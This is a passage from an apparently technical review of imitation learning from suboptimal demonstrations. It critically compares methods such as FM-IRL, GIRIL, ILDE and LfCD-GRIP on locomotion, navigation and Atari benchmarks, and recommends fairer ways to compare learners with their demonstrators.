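The teacher generates a state and an action a_G that resemble the demonstrator's data, and a_π is the student's action in that state. The penalty is meant to stop a flexible discriminator from overfitting the demonstrations and giving misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. β is 2 in the main experiments. In a task where a robot arm picks up a block, values of 0.5, 1 and 2 all worked better than no penalty.

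The penalty is effectively behavioral cloning on synthetic demonstrations with a squared-error loss. It may average out random variation, but the learner would still copy a consistent habit such as demonstrator B's detour.

The generated actions may not be good copies either, because the published algorithm updates the teacher only with the loss for telling the two labels apart. That loss depends on the difference between the two distances, so increasing both equally would leave D the same but could make the generated actions worse.

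### Five Walker2d demonstrators

Wan and colleagues compared FM-IRL with two forms of behavior cloning on their five sets of Walker2d demonstrations. One form uses a diffusion model as the policy and the other a flow model. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over four seeds, with each average as a percentage of the demonstrator's return.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's return | Diffusion cloning | Flow cloning | FM-IRL |
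|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 247 ± 19 (93%) | 218 ± 20 (82%) | 99 ± 5 (37%) |
| 2 | 1,966 | 1,270 ± 144 (65%) | 1,342 ± 168 (68%) | 2,093 ± 312 (106%) |
| 3 | 2,662 | 1,710 ± 155 (64%) | 1,579 ± 176 (59%) | 2,618 ± 357 (98%) |
| 4 | 4,654 | 1,815 ± 150 (39%) | 1,747 ± 173 (38%) | 4,061 ± 421 (87%) |
| 5 | 5,357 | 2,091 ± 169 (39%) | 2,014 ± 200 (38%) | 4,287 ± 434 (80%) |

The text of the paper claims that FM-IRL outperformed demonstrators 2 and 3, but FM-IRL's average exceeded only demonstrator 2's and fell 44 points short of demonstrator 3's. The 128-point margin over demonstrator 2 is less than half the standard deviation between seeds, and a 95% confidence interval for it includes zero.

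With demonstrator 1, FM-IRL did worse than both forms of cloning. Wan and colleagues suggest that such poor data contain too little information to infer a meaningful reward. Walker2d gives 1 point per step for staying upright, so a return of 99 means the student typically fell within about 100 steps, unless it was walking backward.

For the other four demonstrators, FM-IRL clearly outperformed cloning, by more than a factor of two for demonstrators 4 and 5. But its return rose and fell with the demonstrator's. When trained on demonstrator 2, it reached only 39% of demonstrator 5's return, though it could have come close to that return if it had inferred that the aim was to walk forward quickly. We would expect this pattern from a method that tries to match its demonstrator's occupancy.

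The results for demonstrator 5 also suggest that flaws in the demonstrations were not cloning's main problem. Demonstrator 5 was the strongest in the table and had the fewest flaws to copy, yet cloning's return was 61% lower than the demonstrator's. Compounding errors or too few recordings are more likely causes, and acting in the environment can help with both. FM-IRL's advantage over cloning could therefore come largely from practice in the environment.

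The table includes no other adversarial method, so it cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the flow-based reward. Running GAIL and DRAIL, which also practice in the environment, on the same five sets of recordings would have provided that comparison. Adding FM-IRL's penalty to both would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the penalty. The paper also describes the demonstrators only by their returns, so it is unclear whether the weaker ones made random mistakes, which a learner might average out, or consistent ones.

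### Maze2d and Ant-goal

Wan and colleagues compared FM-IRL with other adversarial methods using their standard demonstrations. VAIL is a variant of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use. The navigation columns show success rates and the locomotion columns show average returns, both over four seeds.

| Method | Maze2d | Ant-goal | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
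| Diffusion cloning | 56.2% | 82.1% | 1,433 | 2,204 |
| Flow cloning | 54.2% | 83.3% | 1,950 | 2,385 |
| GAIL | 69.0% | 64.7% | 2,922 | 1,698 |
| VAIL | 63.6% | 76.6% | 2,878 | 1,157 |
| AIRL | 82.4% | 54.7% | 8 | −5 |
| DRAIL | 77.8% | 71.4% | 3,183 | 3,123 |
| FM-IRL | 87.3% | 82.3% | 3,359 | 4,164 |

In Maze2d, FM-IRL scored about 31 points higher than diffusion cloning but only five points higher than AIRL, a much older method. In Ant-goal, it performed about as well as both forms of cloning. Wan and colleagues explain that the route to the target is simple and the demonstrations cover it fully, so the student has little to gain from exploring.

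The FM-IRL paper does not report the demonstrators' success rates for either navigation task, so the results can't show whether any learner exceeded its demonstrator. It also does not test suboptimal demonstrations in navigation, and the evidence that FM-IRL copes with flawed data comes entirely from Walker2d.

On Walker2d, GAIL, VAIL and AIRL all practiced in the environment but scored below both forms of cloning, while DRAIL and FM-IRL scored above both. Practice alone is therefore not enough, and the design of the reward matters when the demonstrations are good. FM-IRL's lead over DRAIL is harder to interpret because FM-IRL has both a flow-based discriminator and the penalty, and the only reported test without the penalty was on the block-lifting task.

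AIRL, which uses the same reward formula as DRAIL and FM-IRL, failed on the two locomotion tasks. The formula also failed on both tasks when Wang combined it with GAIL's discriminator. DRAIL succeeded with it here without a penalty to keep its policy close to the demonstrator's, so the formula can evidently work on these tasks with a different discriminator.

### A teacher that corrects the student

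Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, published a revised account of the method in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, where they call it FA-OPD. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, on another's outputs, and "on-policy" means doing this in states the student itself reaches.

FA-OPD computes its reward as FM-IRL does, except that it divides both distances by a temperature of 0.1 to keep D from saturating. For the penalty, FM-IRL compares actions in states that the teacher generates, whereas FA-OPD uses the teacher to generate an action in each state the student visits. This resembles DAgger, except that the actions come from a model of the demonstrator rather than the demonstrator. That model can be wrong in the unfamiliar states where its guidance matters most.

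The paper also provides a formal reason for using the flow error as a reward. Half the distance equals a quantity that depends only on the state-action pair, minus a lower bound on the pair's log-probability under the model. When the two distances for a pair are subtracted, the first quantity cancels. If the model fits both sets of data well, the reward therefore approaches, apart from a constant scale,

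log[d_E(s,a) / d_π(s,a)],

where d_E and d_π are the occupancies of the demonstrator and the student.

This makes the reward better founded, but it also shows why the reward would not normally take the student past the demonstrator. As with GAIL, a student that always moves right across the floor of squares would earn less than one that pauses like demonstrator A. A more accurate discriminator would only reward pausing more reliably.

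Wan and colleagues argue that the teacher can still help a student choose well among several strategies. In their example, 40% of demonstrations go left first through a maze and 60% go right first. A student that averages the two goes straight ahead and fails, while one that recognizes both can commit to the better route. But the reward depends on how common each route is, not how fast it is. Once the student always goes right, that route is more common in its own data than in the demonstrations, so the reward starts to favor going left, even if going right is faster.

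FA-OPD's Walker2d table repeats FM-IRL's figures exactly, including the standard deviations, and so does its table for the six main tasks. The results are therefore neither a replication nor a new test of flawed demonstrations, and they cannot show what the new penalty contributes.

The new experiments instead reduced the amount of data. The Maze2d demonstrations covered between 25% and 100% of possible scenarios, and the Walker2d demonstrations contained between 1,000 and 2,500 steps.

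| Method | Maze2d, 25% coverage | Maze2d, full coverage | Walker2d, 1,000 steps | Walker2d, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion cloning | 52.7% | 89.2% | 1,573 | 2,468 |
| GAIL | 65.3% | 86.2% | 903 | 965 |
| AIRL | 81.4% | 87.3% | −7 | −5 |
| DRAIL | 80.6% | 86.4% | 1,459 | 3,067 |
| FA-OPD | 82.7% | 97.2% | 3,027 | 4,369 |

In Walker2d, FA-OPD did nearly as well with 1,000 steps as DRAIL did with 2,500. In the maze with the least coverage, it was about one point ahead of AIRL. This comparison includes adversarial methods, so it is better evidence for the design than the table of five demonstrators, but it concerns missing data rather than flawed data. Diffusion cloning's return rose with more steps, which also supports the view that too few recordings held cloning back in the earlier tests.

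Another new experiment compared different kinds of policy trained on the same learned reward in Maze2d. The ordinary student network succeeded 87.5% of the time, while none of the flow policies exceeded 16.1%, even with the teacher's corrections. This supports the choice of a simple student, but it does not show whether a flow-based reward is better than any other, because all the policies used the same reward.

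In an appendix, Wan and colleagues answer the objection that their returns are mostly at or below the demonstrators'. They write that they claim robustness relative to other methods, and that the learned policy "can hardly surpass expert demonstration" because it learns entirely from the demonstrator's data. Later in the appendix, they suggest that exceeding the demonstrator in some experiments shows that the teacher has captured a general strategy behind the behavior, but the Walker2d results fit their first statement better.

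### Recovering a reward from a diffusion policy

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, do without a discriminator. Their method, EnergyFlow, starts from the assumption that the demonstrator chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

If a demonstrator chooses actions with probability π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), then log π(a|s) rises and falls with Q(s,a)/α as the action changes. Here Q is the long-run value of an action, including a bonus for randomness, and α controls how random the demonstrator is. A diffusion policy learns which small changes to an action would make it more probable, and under this assumption the same changes would make it more valuable.

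An ordinary diffusion policy predicts these directions separately for each noisy action, and they may contradict one another. For instance, they could imply that one action is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. EnergyFlow prevents this by having the network output a single number, the energy E(s,a), and calculating the directions from its slope. If training succeeds,

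E(s,a) = −Q(s,a)/α + c(s),

so the action with the lowest energy in a state is the one with the highest value. The guarantee degrades gradually. If the learned slope is wrong by at most 0.1 everywhere, the estimated difference in energy between two actions 0.5 apart is wrong by at most 0.05.

Like choosing the demonstrator's most common action, this ranking would correct demonstrator A's pauses but not demonstrator B's detour. The method assumes that the demonstrator's preferences are correct and only their execution is random, so it assigns high value to a consistent bad habit.

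The unknown offset c(s) can also make some states look better than others for no good reason, though it does not affect the ranking of actions within a state. To remove it, Ji and colleagues compare each action's energy with the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. The resulting reward is high when an action is much better than a random one. This is still not the true reward, because it is higher in states where the choice of action matters a lot, so adding it up over an episode could favor a policy that spends extra time in such states.

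Ji and colleagues tested the reward on two simulated manipulation tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two robot arms. Reinforcement learning stopped improving early with the raw energy, but with the centered version it nearly matched the success rate of a learner given a detailed true reward. Combining the centered reward with a true reward for success worked best, but that learner no longer relied on demonstrations alone.

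On the nut task, reinforcement learning with the centered reward reached a 95.3% success rate, the same as EnergyFlow's cloned policy, which needs no reinforcement learning. The recovered reward was therefore good enough to train a new policy, but it did not measurably improve on cloning.

None of these experiments tested suboptimal demonstrations. The simulated tasks in which Ji and colleagues used the reward had demonstrations from proficient human operators, and the robustness tests changed the starting positions of objects but not the quality of the data. The experiments also included no locomotion or navigation tasks.

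## Rewards for novelty and for progress toward a goal

A reward for resembling the demonstrator gives a learner no incentive to find better behavior, so some methods supplement or replace it. Novelty rewards encourage the learner to reach situations unlike the demonstrations, some of which may be improvements. Progress rewards encourage it to get closer to where the demonstrations ended, by any route.

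### Paying for failed predictions

Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020), in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, proposed GIRIL, which learns from the demonstrations what usually happens next and rewards the learner when something else happens. The model has two parts. An encoder looks at a state s and the next state s′ and produces a code z for the action that connects them. A decoder takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Training on the recordings maximizes

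log p(s′|z,s) − KL(q(z|s,s′) ‖ p(z|s)) − α · KL(q(â|s,s′) ‖ π_E(a|s)).

The first term favors accurate predictions. The second keeps the code close to what would be predicted from the state alone, and the third moves the encoder's estimate â toward the demonstrator's action.

The model then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains a policy on the reward

r = λ · ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²,

where s′ is now the state the learner reached and ŝ′ is the decoder's prediction.

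Suppose the model has learned from demonstrator B, whose recordings contain moves up, right and down but never left. If the robot steps left from column 3 to column 2 and the model predicted column 4, the prediction is off by 2 and the reward is 4 (with λ = 1). Moving right along the direct route may earn almost nothing, because the recordings contain many moves to the right and the model can probably predict this one. The robot therefore earns most by doing what B never did, such as walking away from the goal. The reward is never negative, and it doesn't shrink with repetition because the model never learns from the robot's own experience. A robot that maximized this reward would wander until the horizon and score −100.

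Atari games suit this reward better. A player who survives and clears targets often reaches new screens, so novelty and score can rise together.

### GIRIL on Atari

Yu and colleagues gave GIRIL a "one-life demonstration" of each of six games, which ends when the player first loses a life. The demonstrators were programs trained for 10 million steps on the true reward. The learners trained for 50 million steps on the learned reward. The table gives scores averaged over five seeds. The curiosity method also rewards prediction errors but uses an ordinary predictive network instead of GIRIL's generative model.

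| Game | Demonstration, one life | Demonstrator, full game | Curiosity | GIRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 669 | 993 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 2,557 | 3,202 |
| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 369 | 427 |
| Q\*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 30,071 | 42,706 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 898 | 2,022 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 17,292 | 23,544 |

Yu and colleagues report that GIRIL scores up to five times as high as the demonstration, but that figure compares GIRIL's full games with a recording of one life. Compared with the demonstrator's full games, GIRIL's best result is 3.2 times the score, on Q\*bert, where other agents have scored highly by exploiting a loophole. On Kung Fu Master, GIRIL beats the demonstrator by only 55 points, or 0.2%.

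Part of the gain may come from a bias toward survival. An agent trained on Brown and colleagues' constant reward outscored GIRIL on Beam Rider, although the two set-ups differ. The constant-reward agent did much worse than GIRIL on Breakout and Seaquest, so survival is unlikely to explain GIRIL's scores in those games.

Yu and colleagues credit GIRIL's success partly to random variation in the reward, which comes from mixing the encoder's estimate into the action before the decoder makes its prediction. But the main results use the version without this mixing. Scores on Seaquest and Kung Fu Master fell below the demonstrator's with 0.1% mixing, the smallest amount they tried.

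GIRIL also learned to balance a single and a double pendulum from one demonstration each. It did better than the other imitation methods but scored below the demonstrator, with 990 against 1,000 on the single pendulum and 9,165 against 9,355 on the double.

### Adding novelty to imitation

Zhao and colleagues combine GIRIL's reward with an adversarial one in a method called ILDE. In theory, the learner minimizes

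max over r in R of [J_r(demonstrator) − J_r(π)] − λ · N(π),

where N(π) is the policy's expected total prediction error. The first part is the adversarial objective that copying the demonstrator minimizes when R is symmetric. The second makes some departures worthwhile.

For example, suppose copying the demonstrator gives a gap of 0 and no novelty, for a total of 0. Another policy is worse than the demonstrator by 2 under the least favorable reward but collects 1 unit of novelty, for a total of 2 − λ. If λ is above 2, the learner prefers the second policy, whether or not departing from the demonstrator raises the true return. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that it will.

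Zhao and colleagues prove that a theoretical version of ILDE approaches the best value of this objective. Halving the remaining error takes about eight times as many practice episodes, and some error also comes from having few demonstrations. The proof therefore guarantees a good compromise between imitation and novelty, but not a higher return than the demonstrator's. They acknowledge that it does not apply directly to the version in their experiments.

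That version adds three rewards at every step:

- an imitation reward from VAIL, the GAIL variant
- λ times GIRIL's prediction error, with λ = 10
- an exploration bonus, log(d + 1), where d is the distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbor in the latest batch of experience.

The exploration bonus is high in states the learner has rarely visited recently and shrinks as the learner visits them more. GIRIL's reward instead depends only on how the new experience differs from the demonstrations. None of the three rewards can be negative, so each also encourages longer games.

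### ILDE's six Atari games

For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept only a tenth of each one-life demonstration, which left about 200 steps of Demon Attack and about 12 of Star Gunner. The demonstrators again trained for 10 million steps and the learners for 50 million. The next table gives ILDE's average score over ten seeds, the standard deviation, and the ratio of that average to the demonstrator's.

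| Game | Demonstrator | ILDE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 11,453 ± 2,319 | 5.97 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 64,498 ± 13,294 | 7.31 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 59,109 ± 25,575 | 2.64 |
| Q\*bert | 6,246 | 70,566 ± 75,310 | 11.30 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 23,716 ± 16,790 | 3.64 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 25,361 ± 38,557 | 1.13 |
| Average ratio | | | 5.33 |

ILDE's average score is above the demonstrator's in all six games, but the evidence is very weak for Star Gunner, where the margin is 2,866 points and the standard error of ILDE's average is about 12,200. The standard deviation in that game is far above the mean, and scores can't fall below zero, which implies that a few seeds did very well and most did poorly. In the other five games, the margin is at least 2.7 standard errors.

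Q\*bert contributes the most to the average ratio, and its ratio is uncertain for another reason. The GIRIL and ILDE papers both list a Q\*bert demonstration with 787 steps in the first life and 1,881 in the full game, so they may have used the same recording. But the GIRIL paper gives the demonstrator's average score as 13,442, while the ILDE paper gives it as 6,246. With the GIRIL paper's figure, ILDE would still score far above the demonstrator, but its ratio on Q\*bert would be 5.2 instead of 11.3, and its average over the six games would be 4.3.

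ILDE's longer training does not explain most of its advantage over the demonstrator. In Beam Rider, Demon Attack, Battle Zone and Q\*bert, ILDE permanently overtook the demonstrator within 6 million steps, fewer than the 10 million used to train the demonstrator. It took about 42 million steps in Krull and 47 million in Star Gunner.

### How much depends on the demonstrator

Removing parts of the reward shows where the high scores come from. All figures in this table are ratios to the demonstrator's score.

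| Game | Full ILDE | No imitation reward | Prediction error alone | No prediction error | Imitation reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5.97 | 5.97 | 4.44 | 1.69 | 0.05 |
| Demon Attack | 7.31 | 6.91 | 8.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Battle Zone | 2.64 | 1.95 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Q\*bert | 11.30 | 8.67 | 12.25 | 1.74 | 0.60 |
| Krull | 3.64 | 4.22 | 3.21 | 0.13 | 1.22 |
| Star Gunner | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
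| Average | 5.33 | 4.71 | 4.87 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

Without the imitation reward, the learner averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score, 88% of the full method's ratio, and beat the demonstrator in five of the six games. The difference from the full method was not large in any game compared with the variation between seeds, so the imitation reward may add little or nothing. GIRIL's prediction error is essential, because without it the average fell to 0.64 times the demonstrator's score.

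The demonstrations still matter in principle because they train the prediction model, but a model trained on 12 steps of Star Gunner can't have learned much about how to play it. The experiments don't include a learner rewarded only by the exploration bonus, or one whose prediction model was trained without demonstrations. Either comparison would have shown how much of the score depends on the demonstrator.

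A test with noisy demonstrations raises the same doubt. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the demonstrator's actions in Beam Rider with random ones. ILDE scored 11,453 with no random actions, 9,728 with 30% and 10,735 with 50%. They interpret this as robustness to noise, but a method that hardly used the demonstrator's choices would produce the same result.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE assumes a task compatible with seeking novelty, and they attribute its results partly to "an alignment between the extrinsic reward and seeking novelty". The Atari results are good evidence that an agent can exceed a demonstrator without seeing the true reward, but much weaker evidence that it can do so by working out what the demonstrator wanted.

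### Smaller gains in locomotion

ILDE outperformed other methods by a smaller margin on simulated robots. Zhao and colleagues used four demonstrations per task and ten random seeds. The tasks included Reacher, in which a simple arm must touch a target, and HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid body must get up from the floor.

| Task | Imitation reward alone | GIRIL | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −499 | −60 | −51 |
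| Hopper | 1,264 | 1,447 | 1,878 |
| Walker2d | 879 | 997 | 998 |
| HumanoidStandup | 52,635 | 76,134 | 77,887 |

The abstract claims performance beyond the expert on these tasks too, but readers cannot check this from the reported results because the paper does not give the demonstrators' returns, either in the main table or in the appendix on the experiments. The appendix gives only the source of the demonstrations, a public code repository.

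ILDE's returns also look low for these tasks. Its 998 on Walker2d is about what a robot earns by standing upright for a full episode, and its 1,878 on Hopper is about half of Gymnasium's reward threshold. Adding ILDE's extra rewards to HyPE, a newer adversarial method, raised the Hopper return to 3,373 with a single demonstration, again with no return reported for the demonstrator.

### Paying for progress

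In tasks with a clear goal, a learner can learn the goal from the demonstrations without copying how the demonstrator reached it. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to people whose equipment keeps them from showing the best behavior. One example is a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time.

Their method, LfCD-GRIP, trains a network f(s) to estimate how close each state is to the goal. For a demonstrated state with k steps left, the target is δ^k, where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, the goal has a value of 1, a state five steps away 0.77 and a state ten steps away 0.60. The learner's reward for moving from s to s′ is

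f(s′) − f(s).

This reward does not depend on the demonstrator's actions. Going around in a loop earns nothing in total, because the learner loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Ignoring discounting, every route from the same start to the goal earns the same total. Discounting generally favors arriving sooner.

An earlier method by Youngwoon Lee and colleagues used such a reward, but it trained f toward zero in every state the learner visited. This keeps the network from giving high values to states absent from the demonstrations, but it also makes the reward count a shortcut as a loss of progress.

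LfCD-GRIP corrects this by filling in values along the learner's own trajectories. It finds states where f is reliable by running the network several times with random units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. A state counts as reliable if its outputs vary no more than those of the most uncertain demonstrated state. If a stretch of the learner's trajectory starts and ends in reliable states, the method assigns the states in between evenly spaced distances to the goal. Early in training, it replaces most of these new values with zero, then gradually uses more of them. Without this gradual increase, the learner failed at a task in which a robot arm picks up an object.

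### A shortcut for demonstrator B

B's detour takes ten steps, so the starting square has a value of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The direct route takes eight steps through squares that B never visited. Under the earlier method, those squares have a value of zero, so the first step to the right costs 0.60 and the last step earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

- B's detour: 0.382
- direct route, unvisited squares at zero: 0.333
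- direct route, values filled in: 0.386.

The earlier reward therefore favors the detour. But if the robot reaches the goal by the direct route while exploring, LfCD-GRIP can fill in values for the squares between the start and the goal. The square halfway along gets a distance of 5 and therefore a value of 0.77, which makes the direct route slightly better than the detour. The same reward discourages demonstrator A's pauses, because standing still makes no progress and delays later rewards.

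This solves a problem that averaging, weighting and noise-based rankings could not, but it relies on the designer's assumption that only reaching the goal matters and that sooner is better. The recordings would be the same whether B went around out of bad habit, because of a limited joystick or for a good reason. If B went around because the direct row was slippery, LfCD-GRIP would still send the robot straight across it.

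### Tests with constrained demonstrators

Li and colleagues first tested this on a small grid maze. The demonstrator was a planner that could move only up, down, left and right, and its best route took 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally, which made a 24-step route possible. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, while every other method averaged more than 32. But training f on the demonstration for ten rounds beforehand, instead of two, raised LfCD-GRIP's average to 33.5 steps, longer than the demonstrator's best route.

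In Maze2d, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available force in each direction, while the learner could use all of it. The table shows average episode lengths, counting each failed attempt as 400 steps, the maximum.

| Maze2d agent | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator with limited force | 264 |
| Earlier progress reward | 113 |
| LfCD-GRIP | 103 |

The learner needed less than half as many steps as its demonstrator. Most of the improvement came from the earlier progress reward, and filling in values removed only about ten more steps. Li and colleagues also tried adding a constant penalty per step to the earlier reward, but none of the three penalty sizes matched that reduction, and the average stayed between 111 and 119 steps.

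The learner could also push ten times as hard as the demonstrator, which partly explains its advantage, so its shorter episodes do not imply that it found a better route or plan. A demonstrator with the same force would be a stricter comparison. LfCD-GRIP also had the shortest episodes of the methods tested when a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and, in a separate task, push one. In the pushing task, its advantage grew as the demonstrator's movements became more restricted.

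People used a game controller to pick up a cube with a simulated arm, moving the arm along one axis at a time. Li and colleagues trained on 550 of these demonstrations in simulation and then ran the policies on a real arm. LfCD-GRIP finished in 12 seconds and the cloned policy in 100. Li and colleagues call this ten times faster, though it is closer to eight. They do not report how long the people took, so the test does not measure LfCD-GRIP's advantage over the demonstrators.

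The method needs a recognizable end state, so it fits mazes and pick-up tasks but not Hopper or Walker2d, where the robot should keep moving for as long as possible.

### When the learner also sees the true reward

In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) report agents that clearly outscored suboptimal demonstrators, but these agents received the true reward. Their method, DIIQN, extends DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action.

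The recordings show only states, so the agent infers each missing action from the most similar transition in its own experience. For each of its own steps, it also looks up what a demonstrator did in a similar state. It then minimizes

Φ · L_demonstrator + (1 − Φ) · L_agent.

The two losses measure errors in the estimated values of the demonstrator's action and the agent's action, and both include the environment's true reward. The weight Φ rises when the demonstrator's action looks better than the agent's, the agent has trained enough in similar states, and the inferred action is reliable.

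In tests on simplified versions of five Atari games, DIIQN scored 24% to 130% higher than DQN in four and about the same in the fifth. In Space Invaders, where the demonstrators scored 95, DIIQN reached 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions and 186 with 100,000. Over the 5 million training steps, Φ rose, leveled off and then fell nearly to zero, so by the end the agent was learning almost entirely from its own experience and the true reward.

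Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis made the demonstrators suboptimal by ending DQN agents' training while their scores could still improve. Ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore have outperformed them without any demonstrations, so the informative comparison is with DQN. That comparison shows that flawed demonstrations can speed up learning when a reward is available, but not that a learner can infer a better objective from them.

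When the agent cannot copy the demonstrator's moves, an extension of DIIQN searches for a short series of the agent's own moves that rejoins the demonstrator's path. In a grid maze, it learned the best route in 43,000 steps, compared with 121,000 for DQN. LfCD-GRIP addresses a similar problem, but the DIIQN extension learns from a true reward that already penalizes every step, so its agent does not have to infer that a shorter route is better.

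## Comparing learner and demonstrator fairly in locomotion and navigation

Many reported wins over a demonstrator are hard to judge because the researchers either kept only the best run or left out the demonstrator's own score. A better test needs more runs and baselines than most papers include, and a way to pick the reported policy without using the true reward.

### Measuring the demonstrator

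The learner is judged against the demonstrator's average return, so that average needs to be as reliable as the learner's. If the demonstrator is a program, it can easily play hundreds of extra episodes. If its returns have a standard deviation of 500, the standard error of its average is 224 after five episodes and 35 after 200. In Brown and colleagues' HalfCheetah data, the average and the best demonstration are both 187.7, which suggests that there was only one demonstration, too few to estimate how much the demonstrator's returns vary.

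The extra demonstrator episodes should be separate from the training data. A learner trained on three demonstrations that happened to go badly could beat their average while only matching the demonstrator's usual performance. A person can't repeat a task hundreds of times, so comparisons with human demonstrators have to account for the uncertainty in their average performance.

Demonstrator programs often act partly at random while being recorded, whereas researchers usually switch off the learner's randomness for evaluation. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices and found that agents perform better when evaluated without this randomness. A fair test therefore switches off the demonstrator's randomness too. A learner that beats only the partly random demonstrator has still improved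 on the recordings, but switching off the demonstrator's randomness would also have improved on them.

Studies should also report the best demonstration's score, the number of demonstrations it was chosen from, and the optimal score. A planner can calculate the optimum for a simple maze, but for Walker2d, studies have to use the score of the strongest known policy instead.

### Varying the kind of flaw

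Demonstrators A and B have the same return but need different remedies, so a test that varies only the demonstrator's return can't show which flaws a method overcomes. The datasets should include several kinds of flaw at matching levels of return.

| Flaw | In locomotion | In navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Stop the program's training early | Stop the program's training early |
| Action noise | Replace some of a strong program's actions with random ones | Same |
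| Consistent habit | Train the program with a speed limit | Send it through an unnecessary waypoint |
| Mixture | Pool recordings from weak and strong programs | Same |

Researchers could adjust each flaw until the demonstrator's return is 25%, 50% or 75% of the way from a random policy's return to that of the strongest known program, which gives 12 datasets per task. A method that only averages out mistakes should beat the noisy demonstrators but just match the speed-limited ones. Beating the speed-limited demonstrators would therefore be better evidence than beating the noisy ones that the learned reward captured the aim of the task, unless the designer had built a preference for speed into the method.

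*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a public library of 338 datasets, including "simple", "medium" and "expert" locomotion data from different stages of training. The stages can differ in style as well as quality. In Ant, the expert gallops but sometimes falls, while the medium agent walks quickly and stably. The older D4RL collection includes a medium-expert type, which *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes as half medium and half expert data. A comparison using mixed data should report each source's average separately, because a learner can beat the overall average by copying the better source.

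At least one dataset should come from people. Orsini and colleagues found that the difference-of-logarithms reward worked best with demonstrations from programs, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human demonstrations. Letting the discriminator see actions as well as states usually helped with program demonstrations and hurt with human ones. This pattern may not be general, because the human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. But people do pause to think, and these demonstrators could stop when they considered the task done, while the learner had to act for exactly 200 steps.

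### Baselines

Each baseline tests a simpler explanation for a learner's success.

| Baseline | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Cloning | The learned reward added nothing |
| Cloning, always taking the most likely action | The gain came from averaging out random mistakes |
| Constant reward of +1 or −1 per step | The gain came from prolonging or shortening episodes |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | The learned reward was about as useful as the real one |

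For continuous actions, the most likely action is usually the center of the cloned policy's distribution. Testing both a positive and a negative constant reward is useful because a task can favor either long or short episodes.

Reinforcement learning on the true reward also helps explain why a learner fails. If training on the true reward fails too, the problem may be the training algorithm or the amount of practice rather than the learned reward. Freire and colleagues included this baseline in their diagnostic tests for this purpose. However, the baseline's score is not always an upper limit. In *D4RL* (2020), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had a raw score of 0 on all six AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal. A planner with a good walking controller is a more useful reference for those tasks.

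### Equal data, practice and tuning

Every method should receive the same recordings in full. Following earlier work, Orsini and colleagues kept only every 20th state-action pair to make the tasks harder. Eleven recordings of 1,000 steps would then provide 550 pairs instead of 11,000. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) did not subsample in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, and they argue that doing so has little practical justification. Subsampling particularly weakens cloning, which has no other source of information, so it can exaggerate the benefit of a learned reward.

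Online methods should also get the same number of environment steps. At least one baseline should be an online learner trained with the same algorithm but a different reward, to separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of practice.

Tuning is harder to equalize because methods have different settings. One solution is to try the same number of random combinations of settings for each method. Orsini and colleagues estimated what a researcher could expect from trying about 13. The chance that none of the 13 is in the best 5% of combinations is 0.95¹³, or 51%, so a researcher has a roughly even chance of finding one that good.

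Orsini and colleagues also found that the best learning rate for the discriminator depended on how they kept it from overfitting, so varying one setting at a time could have led to the wrong conclusion. Rescaling the networks' inputs often affected performance more than the choice of reward formula or training algorithm. If a new method rescales its inputs and the baselines do not, its advantage may come from the rescaling rather than its reward. Kumar and colleagues suspect that different tuning practices also explain why some studies found cloning better than offline reinforcement learning on expert data and others found the reverse.

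### Selecting policies without the true return

Researchers must choose which settings, training run and checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) to report. They often choose by true return, which is unavailable in real imitation learning.

Hussenot and colleagues measured the effect of this by training more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks. When they chose settings and checkpoints by true return, even cloning sometimes did significantly better than the demonstrator. They call this "an artifact of the policy selection process", since all the methods they tested were designed to copy the demonstrator.

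The next table shows some of their results when they used true return to choose only the settings, either on the test task or on one of the eight other tasks. A score of 1 is the demonstrations' average, and 0 is a random policy. PWIL is another method that tries to match the demonstrator's occupancy.

| Method and test task | Settings chosen on the test task | Settings chosen on another task |
|---|---|---|
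| Cloning, hammering | 1.24 | 0.98 to 1.14 |
| Adversarial imitation, Humanoid | 1.10 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| PWIL, Humanoid | 1.32 | 0.44 to 0.72 |

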